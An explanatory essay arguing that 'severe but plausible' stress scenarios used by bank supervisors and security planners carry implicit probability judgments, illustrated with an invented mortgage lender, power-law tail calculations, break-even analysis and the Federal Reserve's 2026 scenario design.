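# Hidden probability judgments in choosing "plausible" stress scenarios

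## Stress scenarios and the claim that they need no probabilities

In a stress test, an organisation supposes that something bad has happened, such as a deep recession or a major flood, and works out whether it would cope. The supposed event is called a stress scenario. A scenario is deterministic when its designers describe a single event or path of events and work out the consequences without attaching a probability. Bank supervisors, who check that banks can absorb losses, run the best-known tests of this kind. Emergency planners and people who run exercises about accidents and attacks involving artificial intelligence use the same format.

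Designers of stress scenarios often say they take no position on how likely the event is. But they still have to pick an event, and the usual instruction is to pick one that is "severe but plausible". People disagree about whether anyone can follow that instruction without at least roughly judging how often such events happen.

### From premise to loss

Take an invented mortgage lender. It has lent £10 billion and holds £500 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Its supervisor wants that cushion to stay above £350 million even in bad times. So the supervisor writes a scenario: over two years, house prices fall by 30% and unemployment doubles. The lender's analysts estimate that in those conditions borrowers who owe 8% of the money would stop paying, and that selling their homes would recover three quarters of what they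 owe. The loss is

£10 billion × 0.08 × 0.25 = £200 million.

Capital drops to £300 million, which is £50 million short, and the supervisor tells the lender to make up the difference now. Nobody had to say how likely a 30% fall in house prices is.

The calculation includes one probability, the 8%. This is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of an outcome given that something else has happened. Here, it is the chance that a pound of lending goes bad given the scenario. The calculation doesn't include a probability for the scenario itself. An analyst could have good evidence for the 8% and no idea how likely the scenario is.

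In a standard probabilistic model, by contrast, the modeller chooses a probability distribution for the factors that drive gains and losses, such as interest rates and exchange rates (Berkowitz 1999, *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*). A computer draws values at random from that distribution, applies pricing rules to calculate the gain or loss, and repeats this many times to produce a full distribution of losses. In one common variant, the modeller makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and instead draws at random from *T* past observations, each with probability 1/*T*.

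Suppose the lender builds such a model and simulates 10,000 years. In 9,900 of them it loses less than £200 million, and in the other 100 it loses that much or more. Three ways of stating this result recur throughout the subject:

- A percentile is the share of outcomes that lie at or below a given value. A loss of £200 million sits at the 99th percentile. Banks call a percentile of this sort Value-at-Risk.
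- The exceedance frequency is the expected number of events a year at least as severe as a given level. Here it is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01 a year.
- The return period is one divided by the exceedance frequency, so 100 years.

The term "return period" is misleading because losses don't recur at regular intervals. A loss with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. If years are independent, the chance of it occurring at least once during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

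So the lender's directors could hear the figure of £200 million from either exercise. The scenario would show them what a particular housing crash would cost the lender, while the model would show them how often to expect a loss that large, but not what would cause it.

### Severity has a measure and plausibility does not

Severity is the size of the shock in a scenario, measured against a stated reference. A 30% fall in house prices means little until it is compared with other falls. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2017) compare each year's scenario with past recessions and house-price slumps, which also lets them check whether the tests have become harsher or milder over time. In the scenario in the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2014), house prices fall by about 35%, to levels last seen in 2002, and unemployment peaks at around 12%, a rate last seen in the 1980s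 and early 1990s. One can state and argue about severity in this sense without mentioning probability.

Plausibility is harder to define. A working definition is that a plausible event is likely enough to deserve attention, but this makes plausibility sound like a kind of probability, which is the point in dispute. Quagliariello (2009), in *Scenario design and calibration*, found no established measure of a scenario's plausibility and thought that the threshold seemed to depend on the individual risk manager's judgment. This is a problem because the usual definition of a stress test requires a plausible scenario. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervisors, describes a stress test in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) as an evaluation of a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible scenario".

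### Why institutions adopted scenarios

Stress testing predates the financial crisis of 2008. International rules of 1996 called for banks to identify "plausible stress scenarios", and Berkowitz wrote in 1999 that banks and regulators had embraced stress testing as a supplement to Value-at-Risk. The crisis changed how much people trusted Value-at-Risk.

The Basel Committee gave several reasons for that loss of trust. Most risk models assume that historical relationships will continue to hold. After a long calm period the data looked benign, so the models missed both the chance of a severe shock and the weaknesses building in the system. Once the crisis began, correlations that modellers had relied on broke down. Extreme reactions are rare by definition, so they carry little weight in any estimate based on past data, and fast-growing new products had little or no loss data. A scenario avoids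 some of this trouble because its designers can describe an event that has never happened and ask what its effects would be.

Scenarios are also easier to explain. The Committee lists communication, inside and outside the bank, among the purposes of stress testing. Few directors can argue about the 99th percentile of a simulated distribution the way they can about a housing crash.

Before the crisis, according to the Committee, the scenarios that banks called "severe" typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. Risk managers at many banks struggled to persuade senior managers to accept harsher ones, and boards often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. A board that rejects a scenario as implausible seems to have judged its likelihood, even if nobody mentioned a number, and in this case many boards judged it badly.

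After the crisis, supervisors increasingly wrote the scenarios themselves. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018), which replaced the 2009 document, treat stress testing as both a core tool of supervision and part of each bank's risk management. For its 2026 test of 32 banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) chose a recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

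The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* explains that a harsher scenario generally leads to a larger projected fall in a bank's capital, so the bank needs more capital today if it wants to keep paying dividends. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised revisions to the rules that are meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

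### Three claims inside "not a forecast"

Supervisors state that these scenarios are not forecasts. The Federal Reserve says its 2026 scenarios "should not be interpreted as predictions of future economic conditions". In its policy statement, it calls them "hypothetical paths" and warns readers not to regard them as forecasts. The Bank of England (2014) went further when it announced its 2014 test, saying the scenario was "not a forecast or expectation by the Bank of England regarding the likelihood" of the events in it. More recently, the Bank of England (2025) has said more briefly that the scenario is not a forecast but a coherent "tail risk" scenario. The tail is the thin end of a distribution, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie.

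Readers can take a disclaimer like this to mean any of the following:

- **Not a forecast.** The designers do not predict that the event will happen.
- **No number.** The designers did not attach a probability to the event.
- **No judgment of likelihood.** The designers formed no view, even a rough one, about how likely the event is.

Making a forecast, assigning a numerical probability and using a view about likelihood are different things, though people often treat them as the same. The supervisor of the invented lender does not expect house prices to fall by 30%, and she has written no probability down. If asked why she did not choose a fall of 3%, she might answer that falls of that size happen all the time, so surviving one proves nothing. If asked why she did not choose 90%, she might answer that nothing like it is going to happen. She has still used a view about likelihood to choose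 her scenario.

The disclaimer that stress scenarios are not forecasts is plainly true. The Federal Reserve publishes a separate baseline scenario built from the consensus of outside forecasters, and states that even this is not its own forecast. In 2014 the Bank of England plotted its stress scenario on the same charts as the projections of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, and the scenario was far from what the Committee expected.

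The claim that nobody attached a number is also mostly true. When the Federal Reserve consulted on its approach, some respondents asked for a probabilistic method that set severity at a specified percentile. The Board replied in its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2013) that it needed flexibility to capture emerging risks. It based the severe scenario on recessions, though it allowed a probabilistic approach as one option for a milder scenario that it also ran at the time.

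The British case comes closer to giving a probability. The Monetary Policy Committee's charts show its projections as fans, and the Committee would expect each variable to stay inside its fan on 90 occasions out of 100. The Bank of England pointed out that the main variables in its scenario lay outside these fans, and concluded that the scenario was "clearly in the tail of the distribution". But the 90 in 100 applies to each variable separately, and the remaining 10 include unusually good outcomes, so readers can't derive a probability for the whole scenario from it.

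The claim that nobody judged likelihood is harder to defend. The same 2014 document describes the scenario as not "expected, or likely, to materialise". Calling an event unlikely is a judgment of likelihood, and it sets an upper limit. The document then adds that outcomes this bad could still happen, and supports the point by comparing the scenario with the percentiles of 150 years of British data. Ten years later, the Bank of England (2024) described its scenarios as not likely to materialise and, in the next sentence, as "severe but plausible". Together, these phrases imply a wide range of likelihoods, somewhere below likely and above negligible.

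Mark Carney, then Governor, was blunter in the full text of the announcement (Bank of England, 2014), where he called the events in the scenario "extreme, and thus highly unlikely to transpire". The word "thus" shows that he inferred the low likelihood from the severity. His remark is consistent with the disclaimer a few lines earlier if the disclaimer means only that the Bank does not expect these events. If it means that the Bank has no view on their likelihood, Carney contradicted it.

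The evidence about the Federal Reserve is thinner. Its February 2026 announcement mentions revisions to the scenario's sudden shock to financial markets, intended to make shocks consistent across similar exposures and to "enhance plausibility". This suggests that officials had some standard of plausibility and thought the earlier version fell short of it. It is unclear from the announcement whether that standard involved likelihood or only whether the market moves made sense together.

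### The opposing thesis

Berkowitz made an early case against scenarios without probabilities. Stress testing, he wrote, means choosing scenarios that are "costly and rare", yet the probabilities "may never be formally declared", which leaves the results in a "statistical purgatory". The bank has a loss figure but can't tell whether to worry about it. He proposed including the scenario in the ordinary risk model. The risk manager picks a probability *p* for the crisis. The computer then draws from the usual distribution with probability 1 − *p* and from the crisis scenario with probability *p*, producing a single distribution of losses. If the invented lender set *p* at 0.01, about one simulated year in a hundred would be a housing crash. Berkowitz accepted that *p* might be subjective, but thought that having to write it down would impose discipline.

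He complained that designers ought to assign probabilities and don't. The stronger thesis here is that they already do, in a rough way. On this view, anyone who chooses a severity and calls it plausible is committed to a probability, or more often a range of probabilities, for events at least that bad. We can recover this implied probability by asking how often shocks of the chosen size or larger occur. The designer need not have thought of a number, and the range may span a factor of ten or more, but if the thesis is right, other people can ask what the implied probability is and check it against the evidence. The thesis would be wrong if designers could identify severe but plausible events on grounds unrelated to how often such events happen.

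## How a chosen severity implies a frequency

The argument that a choice of severity commits the chooser to a probability starts from a simple fact. Every house-price fall of 40% or more is also a fall of 30% or more, so falls of at least 40% can't be the more common of the two. Write *s* for severity and λ(*s*) for the exceedance frequency at that severity. As *s* rises, λ(*s*) falls, or at most stays level. The rest takes four steps:

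1. Choosing a severity *s* fixes λ(*s*), whether or not anyone knows its value.
2. A designer who wants the scenario to be severe rules out everything below some minimum severity. Since λ falls as *s* rises, this puts a ceiling on the frequency.
3. A designer who wants the scenario to be plausible rules out events too unlikely to deserve attention. This puts a floor under the frequency.
4. So anyone who calls a scenario "severe but plausible" has accepted that its frequency lies between a floor and a ceiling.

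This gives a range of frequencies. Suppose the supervisor of the invented mortgage lender considers anything more frequent than once in 20 years ordinary banking, and would not make a bank hold capital against anything rarer than once in 500 years. Her range runs from 0.002 to 0.05 events a year, a factor of 25. A colleague who uses the same phrase may have a different range, and perhaps neither has written theirs down.

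It is easier to check whether a stress scenario is too likely than whether it is too unlikely. Berkowitz pointed out that a regulator can reject a stress test as too mild if its shocks are only one or two standard deviations. (If outcomes follow a normal distribution, a loss at least two standard deviations worse than average occurs about 2.3% of the time.) To certify a test as sound, he argued, the regulator and the bank would have to agree on the probabilities of unusual or unheard-of events. Managers still need some minimum probability for the scenarios they consider. Berkowitz gave the example of a doomsday scenario that would bankrupt the company but is too unlikely to matter.

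Step 3 is the most open to dispute because it relies on "plausible" meaning "likely enough". If a designer means only that she can explain coherently how the event would happen, her choice implies a maximum probability but no minimum.

### One severity, three frequencies

The step from severity to frequency also depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the lender's records show that it loses £20 million or more about once in ten years. Take that as the reference, *s* = 1, and measure other shocks by how many times larger a loss they would cause. The housing crash in the supervisor's scenario costs £200 million, so it has *s* = 10. Suppose also that frequency falls with severity according to

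λ(*s*) = 0.1 × *s*^(−α) a year.

This is a power law, a common choice for modelling extreme losses. The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as severity increases. If losses arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one of severity *s* or worse within ten years is 1 − exp(−10λ), where λ is the annual rate of such losses.

| α | Doubling the severity divides the frequency by | Return period at *s* = 10 | Chance within ten years |
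|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 years | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 316 years | 3.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 years | 1.0% |

In every row, the lender loses £200 million, ten times its reference loss. But the implied frequency varies by a factor of ten, depending on an exponent that the supervisor never mentioned and may never have considered.

Fifty years of the lender's records would be too few to show whether α is 1 or 2. In that time, the lender should expect five losses at or above the reference. Of those, it should expect 2.5 to be at least twice the reference if α is 1, and 1.25 if α is 2, a difference too small to detect with so few events. The absence of a £200 million loss would not help much either, because the chance of seeing none in 50 years is 61% if α is 1 and 95% if α is 2.

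So two people can agree on how severe a scenario is and on how rare is too rare, yet disagree about whether it is plausible. With the supervisor's floor of once in 500 years, a £200 million loss passes if α is 1 or 1.5 and fails if α is 2. The largest loss she could call plausible is £1 billion if α is 1, £271 million if it is 1.5 and £141 million if it is 2. When a board dismisses a scenario as implausible and the supervisor insists on it, they may be disagreeing about α without realising it.

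### The probability of the story and the probability of the class

The probability of the supervisor's exact scenario is close to zero. House prices almost certainly won't fall by exactly 30% over exactly two years while unemployment exactly doubles. Adding a detail can't make a scenario more likely, and how much less likely it becomes depends on whether the details tend to occur together. This exact probability is a poor measure of plausibility, because it would make every scenario implausible and the most carefully detailed ones the least plausible.

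The lender's extra capital would also absorb a £200 million loss caused by a rise in interest rates, or by the closure of a large employer in a town where the lender does most of its business. The decision therefore depends on the probability of any loss at least this large, and the written scenario is one example of how such a loss could happen. A designer who says that the exact path has almost no chance of happening is right, but this doesn't show that she has avoided judging how likely a loss of that size is.

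She does have to define "at least as bad". The class contains house-price falls of 30% or more if she measures severity by the shock, but if she measures it by the loss, it contains anything that costs the lender £200 million or more, including events unrelated to houses. Loss is the natural measure for a test of capital, as water height would be for a flood-evacuation plan. When several shocks arrive together, there may be no single obvious ranking, which makes the curve λ(*s*) harder to define.

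Berkowitz proposes giving the crisis a probability, which fits this reading because the crisis in his model can be a distribution of unusual shocks. The probability therefore doesn't have to apply to a single path.

Terrorism researchers have faced the same choice. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) studied a proposed US rule on identity documents for people entering by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. They used an insurance-industry model that combines thousands of attack scenarios, each weighted by its estimated probability. They could have asked how many times a year the rule would have to prevent one particular attack, but they thought this was generally less informative for a measure that isn't aimed at a specific kind of attack.

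### Break-even probability

Planners who can't estimate an event's probability can often estimate how much the event would cost and how much protection against it costs. They can then ask how likely the event would have to be for the protection to be worth buying.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, start from the net benefit of a security measure. In slightly different notation, let *p* be the yearly probability of the event without the measure, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the effectiveness of the measure (the share of the expected loss it removes) and *C* its annual cost. Then

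net benefit = *p* × *e* × *L* − *C*.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

*p* = *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose a government could spend $20 million a year on protection against an event that would cost $50 billion. If the protection always works, the break-even probability is 20 million ÷ 50 billion, or 1 in 2,500 a year. If it removes only half the expected loss, the event has to be twice as likely, 1 in 1,250, to justify the same spending.

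A break-even probability can settle a decision even when the event's frequency is very uncertain. Suppose experts disagree about whether the $50 billion event has a return period of 100, 316 or 1,000 years. All three imply an annual probability above the break-even of 1 in 1,250, so the government should buy the protection whichever is right. If the protection removes only a quarter of the expected loss, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 625, and the government should buy it if the return period is 100 or 316 years but not if it is 1,000.

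The loss in the formula should be the average across the class, which is larger than the loss in the story because the class also contains everything worse. Under the power law above, events of at least severity *s* have an average severity of 3*s* if α is 1.5 and 2*s* if α is 2. If α is 1, the average is infinite unless something caps the loss, as the lender's £10 billion of loans does. If the government's losses follow the power law with α equal to 2, the relevant loss is $100 billion and the break-even probability for fully effective protection drops to 1 in 5,000. This assumes that the protection works equally well against the worse events, which it may not.

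Regulators use the method. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes break-even analysis as standard in the US government when an agency can't quantify a rule's benefits. Sunstein, a law professor, had run the White House office that reviews regulations. In a passage he quotes from Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2003) told agencies to ask how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB replaced this guidance in 2023, then rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one.

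In one of Sunstein's examples, a financial rule costs $5 billion and a crisis costs $1 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it has a 1 in 200 chance of averting a crisis. That chance is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the probability that the rule would prevent it. If the rule's cost and its chance of averting a crisis are both annual, and a crisis has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in a given year, the rule has to prevent a quarter of crises to break even.

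Security agencies have particular reason to use the method. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, report that security rules had largely escaped the usual benefit-cost analysis, partly because the probabilities involved are complex or poorly understood. In one case reviewed by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that grades federal rules, the US Transportation Security Administration lacked the data to calculate the risk of an attack, so it ran break-even analyses for four attack scenarios instead.

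Stewart and Mueller applied the formula to three defences against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Extra barriers in front of cockpit doors, at $13.5 million a year, were worth their cost if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeded 0.5% a year, or one in 200 years. Arming pilots was worth the cost if that chance exceeded 2% a year. The air marshal service, at $1.2 billion a year, was worth its cost only if there would otherwise be more than two successful attacks a year. Here *C*/(*eL*) is above one, so it is a frequency, not a probability. Stewart and Mueller left it to the decision-maker, with expert advice, to judge whether the threat was that high.

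The attack frequency that security spending implies also depends heavily on the severity chosen for each attack. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* puts the break-even point for the increase in US security spending at 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year if each does $100 million of damage, or 167 if each does $1 billion.

LaTourrette and Willis used the formula in reverse, taking the expected loss from terrorism as given and solving for how effective the border rule would need to be. With annual losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, the rule had to reduce the risk by 7% to 13% to break even. Halving the estimated losses doubled the reduction needed, to between 14% and 26%. They warned that a break-even figure does not predict what a regulation will achieve.

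### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula is risk-neutral, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $50 million. Stewart and Mueller note that governments normally reason this way because they can absorb losses that would ruin an individual, but that risk aversion seems to dominate decisions about terrorism. If the government in the example counts a catastrophic loss as three times its dollar value, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 7,500.

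Side benefits have a similar effect. A flood barrier that also carries a road is useful even if no flood occurs. If side benefits offset $15 million of the $20 million annual cost, avoided flood losses need to cover only the remaining $5 million, and the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000.

Sunstein observes that some statutes may be so prescriptive that an agency must act regardless of costs and benefits. Nobody can then infer from the agency's spending how likely it thinks the event is.

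### Four versions of the thesis

The claim that a chosen severity implies a probability can mean that the severity has a frequency, that the chooser had one in mind, that readers will infer one, or that the chooser acts as if she had one in mind. The evidence for each meaning is different.

The claim that a chosen severity has some frequency is the easiest to defend. If people can rank events by severity, and the events recur under fairly stable conditions, then events of severity *s* or worse occur at some rate λ(*s*). River floods come close to meeting these conditions. For an event that has never happened, it is less clear what the rate would describe. One reply is to appeal to degrees of belief. *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931) treats probability as the logic of partial belief, separate from statistical frequency, so a person can be 1% confident that something will happen this year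 even if it has never happened before. In any case, we learn little about the person choosing from the fact that a rate exists, because a designer who picked a severity at random would also have fixed a value of λ(*s*).

Whether the chooser had a frequency in mind is a psychological question that algebra can't answer. Officials at the Bank of England clearly had at least a rough view when they called the events in their scenario unlikely. But the Federal Reserve turned down a request to set its severe scenario at a stated percentile, and designers elsewhere may never think in frequencies. Rebonato (2015) placed traditional stress testing in "the awkward land of the unquantifiably possible", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its designers have unstated frequencies in mind.

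What readers infer about a scenario's probability is also an empirical question. A bank director might reason that a supervisor wouldn't spend months on a one-in-a-million event. Others may be unable to infer anything useful, and Berkowitz reported anecdotal evidence that some firms generally ignored their stress-test results for that reason.

The argument best supports the remaining version, that the chooser acts as if she held a probability, though only under certain conditions. This version rests on Ramsey's idea of measuring belief through choice. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if house prices fall by 30% or more this year, and someone would pay 1p for it but no more. Roughly speaking, she treats the probability as 1%. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley interprets Ramsey's theorem as a solution to this measurement problem. Ramsey went further in a short 1929 note, *Probability and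 Partial Belief*, where he replaced his earlier psychological account of subjective probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this later account, a person can have a probability in the relevant sense without ever having thought of a number.

Consistency also requires λ to decrease as severity rises. Suppose someone would sell the ticket on a fall of at least 30% for 2p and pay 3p for one on a fall of at least 40%. If she makes both trades, she loses £1.01 if the fall lands between 30% and 40%, and a penny otherwise. Ramsey said that a "book" can be made against a person whose beliefs are inconsistent in this way.

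A stress scenario gives much less information than a set of bets. Buying protection shows only that the buyer acts as if the probability is at least the break-even figure, and declining it shows only that she acts as if it is at most that figure. The inference also requires values for *e* and *L* and assumes that the buyer is trying to reduce expected losses. Ramsey's method uses many choices to measure both how much a person values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is, but a supervisor may make only one choice a year.

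Spending on air marshals shows how far such an inference can go wrong. By Stewart and Mueller's figures, the US government spends as if it expected more than two otherwise successful hijackings of this kind every year. It would be odd to conclude that officials believe this. They may be risk-averse, value public reassurance, or be spending badly. An absurd-looking implied probability is a good reason to ask which explanation is right, but it isn't evidence of what officials believe.

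Sunstein's more modest claim seems right. He writes that an agency using break-even analysis may have only an intuitive sense of an upper or lower bound, and that this sense "may be doing the real work".

How likely the chooser must think a scenario is also depends on what action the scenario is used to justify. Suppose a one-day planning exercise costs $40,000 in staff time and would reduce the damage from a $50 billion event by 1%. The exercise breaks even if the event has a 1 in 12,500 chance of happening each year, so an official can run it while believing that the event is very unlikely.

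The lender's supervisor has ordered it to find another £50 million of capital. Suppose that capital costs £2.5 million a year to hold, and that in a crash of this size it would avert a quarter of the £1 billion of damage that the lender's failure would cause. The order then breaks even if such a crash has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, which is the frequency in the first row of the table, where α is 1. If α is 1.5 or 2, a £200 million loss is too rare to justify the order on these grounds. Unless the supervisor has other reasons for the order, she is acting as if α is no higher than 1, even if she has never considered its value.

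## How bank supervisors set severity from past crises

Bank supervisors usually set each shock near the worst of a short list of past crises, or somewhat beyond it, because they have no reliable curve linking severity to frequency. They can choose a severity this way without mentioning frequency, but anyone can then look up how often crises of that size have happened.

The Federal Reserve has published its method in detail. It starts from what it calls the recession approach, which requires the economy in the scenario to do at least as badly as it does in a recession, judging by US recessions since the Second World War. It also publishes guides, which are rules or ranges for the size of the shock to each main variable. Guides for unemployment and house prices have existed since 2019. The Federal Reserve's proposal *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress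 Test Models* (November 2025) kept those two and added others, including one for share prices.

### The guides

Under the unemployment guide, the rate climbs by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10%, the Board (the Federal Reserve's governing body) normally raises the peak to 10%. So if unemployment starts at *u*% and the Board picks a rise of *r* points,

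peak = the larger of *u* + *r* and 10, with *r* between 3 and 5.

The Board expects to pick a rise in unemployment of about 4 percentage points in a typical year. If unemployment starts at 8%, that gives a peak of 12%. If it starts at 4.5%, the peak would be only 8.5%, so the 10% minimum applies and the rise becomes 5.5 points. The Federal Reserve describes 10% as the average level unemployment has reached in severe recessions.

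The house-price guide uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income. In the scenario, this ratio falls by at least 25%, or by enough to return it to its low point after the 2007–09 crisis. When houses are expensive relative to incomes, the second condition produces a bigger fall.

For share prices, the guide starts with a fall of 50% and adjusts it for the previous year, as the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) explains. If share prices have risen, the Board adds half the percentage rise to the fall, up to 10 points. If they have dropped, it subtracts half the drop, again up to 10 points. Share prices rose by about 16% in 2025, so the fall in the scenario is

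50 + 16 ÷ 2 = 58%.

The Board had proposed 54% in October 2025, before it had the year-end data.

Most of the other guides are ranges. According to the Federal Reserve, the bottom of a range is generally the least stress that people would find credible, and the top reflects "the most severe plausible realizations of the variable". The bottom and top resemble the ceiling and floor on frequency that "severe but plausible" implies, although the Board doesn't convert either into a frequency.

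For 2026, where the Board had discretion over a variable, it chose a value in or near the upper third of the range. The range for commercial property prices is a fall of 30% to 45%, and the Board proposed 40%, two thirds of the way along. The gap between mortgage rates and government bond yields can widen by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the Board chose 1.3, again two thirds of the way along. We can't conclude that these values are worse than those in two thirds of recessions unless we also know how past recessions are spread across each range.

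### Why the Board did not choose a percentile

The Federal Reserve Board turned down requests for a probabilistic approach in 2013 and considered one again in its 2025 proposal. Under that approach, the Board would have built a forecast from a large economic model and then picked a scenario with a specified likelihood, such as one in the worst 5% or the worst 1% of outcomes. The Board rejected this for three reasons. First, the recession approach guarantees a recession of a chosen severity, whereas the severity of a percentile scenario depends on the forecast. Second, people find it hard to choose a percentile because they think about bad economic outcomes in absolute terms, such as a 10% unemployment rate. Third, any estimate of the uncertainty around a forecast depends on the model.

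These are good reasons for not publishing a percentile, especially the last one. For the invented mortgage lender, the assumed shape of the tail alone changed the frequency of a £200 million loss by a factor of ten. But a 10% unemployment peak still has a percentile in any model's distribution. Choosing between 9% and 11% unemployment should be about as hard as choosing between the worst 5% and the worst 1%, but it feels easier because the numbers are familiar.

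The Board also lists severity and credibility among its principles for designing scenarios. Credibility means that the public and investors trust the results, not that the scenario is likely. The Board's example is its test from early 2009, during the financial crisis. Its scenario had unemployment reaching 8.9% at the end of that year, which was very severe by the standards of the previous 25 years. But actual unemployment was already 8.5% in March and peaked at 10% in October. The test determined how much capital banks had to raise, so a scenario milder than reality could have left some with too little.

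The 2009 test also shows a weakness in counting past crises. By March 2009, 8.9% was close to inevitable because the economy was already deteriorating fast, but an analyst who looked only at the previous 25 years would have concluded that it was very rare. An event's long-run frequency can differ greatly from its probability under current conditions, and a supervisor running a test during a crisis needs to know the latter.

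House prices in the early 2000s raise a similar problem. The index the Federal Reserve uses had rarely fallen before then, so a guide based on past falls might have produced a mild scenario just as borrowing was pushing prices up. The Board says it might have needed to go beyond its guides in this case.

### The 2026 scenario and its critics

The scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* begins when investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. Markets fall, businesses cut jobs and investment, and a long global recession follows. House prices fall by 30%. The table compares four other parts of the scenario with the Board's figures for past recessions. The corporate bond spread is how much more interest companies with a middling credit rating pay than the US government.

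| Variable | 2026 scenario | Past recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 11% in 1982, 10% in 2009, nearly 15% in 2020 |
| Rise in unemployment | 5.5 points | 3 to 5 points in severe recessions other than 2020 |
| Fall in share prices | 58% | 46% in the 1973 recession, 46% in 2001, 48% in 2007–09 |
| Peak corporate bond spread | 5.7 points | About 6 points in 2007–09 |

Peak unemployment and the bond spread are within past experience. The fall in share prices is 10 points larger than any of the three falls the Board lists, and the rise in unemployment is larger than in any severe recession except the one caused by COVID-19. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve had said that the unemployment path "would not reach an implausible level", since even a 5-point rise would be consistent with severe post-war recessions. It added that historical values need not be a binding upper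 limit. On that reasoning, a shock is plausible if something like it has happened before, which is a rough judgment of frequency.

The Board received five comments on the proposed scenarios. The main objections came in a letter of 1 December 2025 from six trade associations, including the Bank Policy Institute (2025), which represents large American and foreign banks. Its members have a direct financial interest in milder scenarios, which generally reduce the capital they need. The Institute had also sued the Board over the stress tests, and the case was on hold while the Board carried out reforms.

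The associations called parts of the scenario "overly severe and implausible given current market dynamics". They had several complaints, and these don't all concern the same thing:

- **Size.** The scenario had commercial property prices falling by 40%, compared with 30% in the 2025 test, although prices started from almost the same level and the fall in GDP was smaller.
- **Speed.** Corporate bond spreads widened in three quarters by more than they had widened in five quarters during the financial crisis. The share-price guide compressed a six-quarter decline into three, which allowed a rate of decline more than twice as fast as any on record.
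- **Combination.** The separate shock to financial markets, which applies to banks with large trading businesses, included correlations that nobody had ever observed.
- **Explanation.** GDP fell by 4.8%, but when the associations ran the Board's published model they got a fall of about 4.1%, and the Board had not explained the difference.

The first two complaints are largely about frequency. The third is partly about whether the story makes sense, and the fourth is about transparency.

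In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board replied with historical evidence where it could. It pointed out that its tests from 2021 to 2024 had used similar falls in commercial property prices, so the 2025 test was the exception. It also noted that about two thirds of the rise in bond spreads during the financial crisis had come in a single quarter, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Where it had no historical support for a shock, the Board appealed to its principle of conservatism and to the test's forward-looking purpose. It argued that events can happen together in future even if they never have before, and that historical experience "is not the only factor" in assessing plausibility.

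That argument alone sets no minimum frequency, but the Board's decisions suggest that it applies a stricter standard. It had proposed a market shock in which oil prices rose by 77% while bond spreads widened by 3.5 points. In the final version it cut the rise in oil prices to 27.9%, on the grounds that history better supported that combination. During the financial crisis, oil prices had risen by more than 20% while spreads widened by more than 3.5 points. In its February announcement, the Board had said only that such changes would "enhance plausibility". Its fuller explanation shows that it was checking the combination against past events as well as asking whether the scenario was coherent.

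### What the two sides' rules imply

The associations and the Board disagree about whether the scenario is implausible, but neither the associations' letter nor the Board's response on severity gives a probability for the whole scenario. Both sides' arguments can still be turned into rough frequencies.

The Bank Policy Institute and its co-signatories wanted the Board to limit the widening of bond spreads to the largest three-quarter move in the published data, 3.5 points. From a starting spread of 1.3 points, that gives a peak of 4.8. Suppose a supervisor applied this rule to everything and treated any shock worse than the record as implausible. If conditions are stable and we have *n* years of data, next year is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n* + 1 years, so the chance that it sets a new record is

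1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

With 50 years of data, that is about 2% a year. On average, the rule would exclude events with a return period of more than about 51 years, which seems a low limit for a test of whether the banking system can survive a severe crisis. The formula assumes stable conditions, and the associations argued that banks and markets now carry less debt than before 2008. If they are right, a new record is less likely than the formula gives. But this is an argument about likelihood, and they didn't estimate how much the likelihood had changed.

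The Board does use percentiles for individual market shocks. According to the associations, its technical documentation places a "large" adverse shock between the 95th and 99th percentiles of historical data, and a "severe" one between the 99th percentile and the historical maximum. To measure how much the choice of percentile matters, the associations applied the Board's method to the cost of insuring the debt of US companies with good credit ratings. They found a shock of 2.14 points at the 97th percentile and 4.68 points at the 99th.

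These two figures are enough to estimate the shape of the tail. Going from the 97th to the 99th percentile cuts the chance of a worse outcome from 3% to 1%, while the shock becomes 2.2 times as large. A power law that fits both points has an exponent α of about 1.4, in the middle of the range from 1 to 2 used for the invented lender. In a market like this, a small change in the chosen percentile makes a large difference to the loss, so a supervisor who says only that a shock is "severe" leaves the size of the loss unclear.

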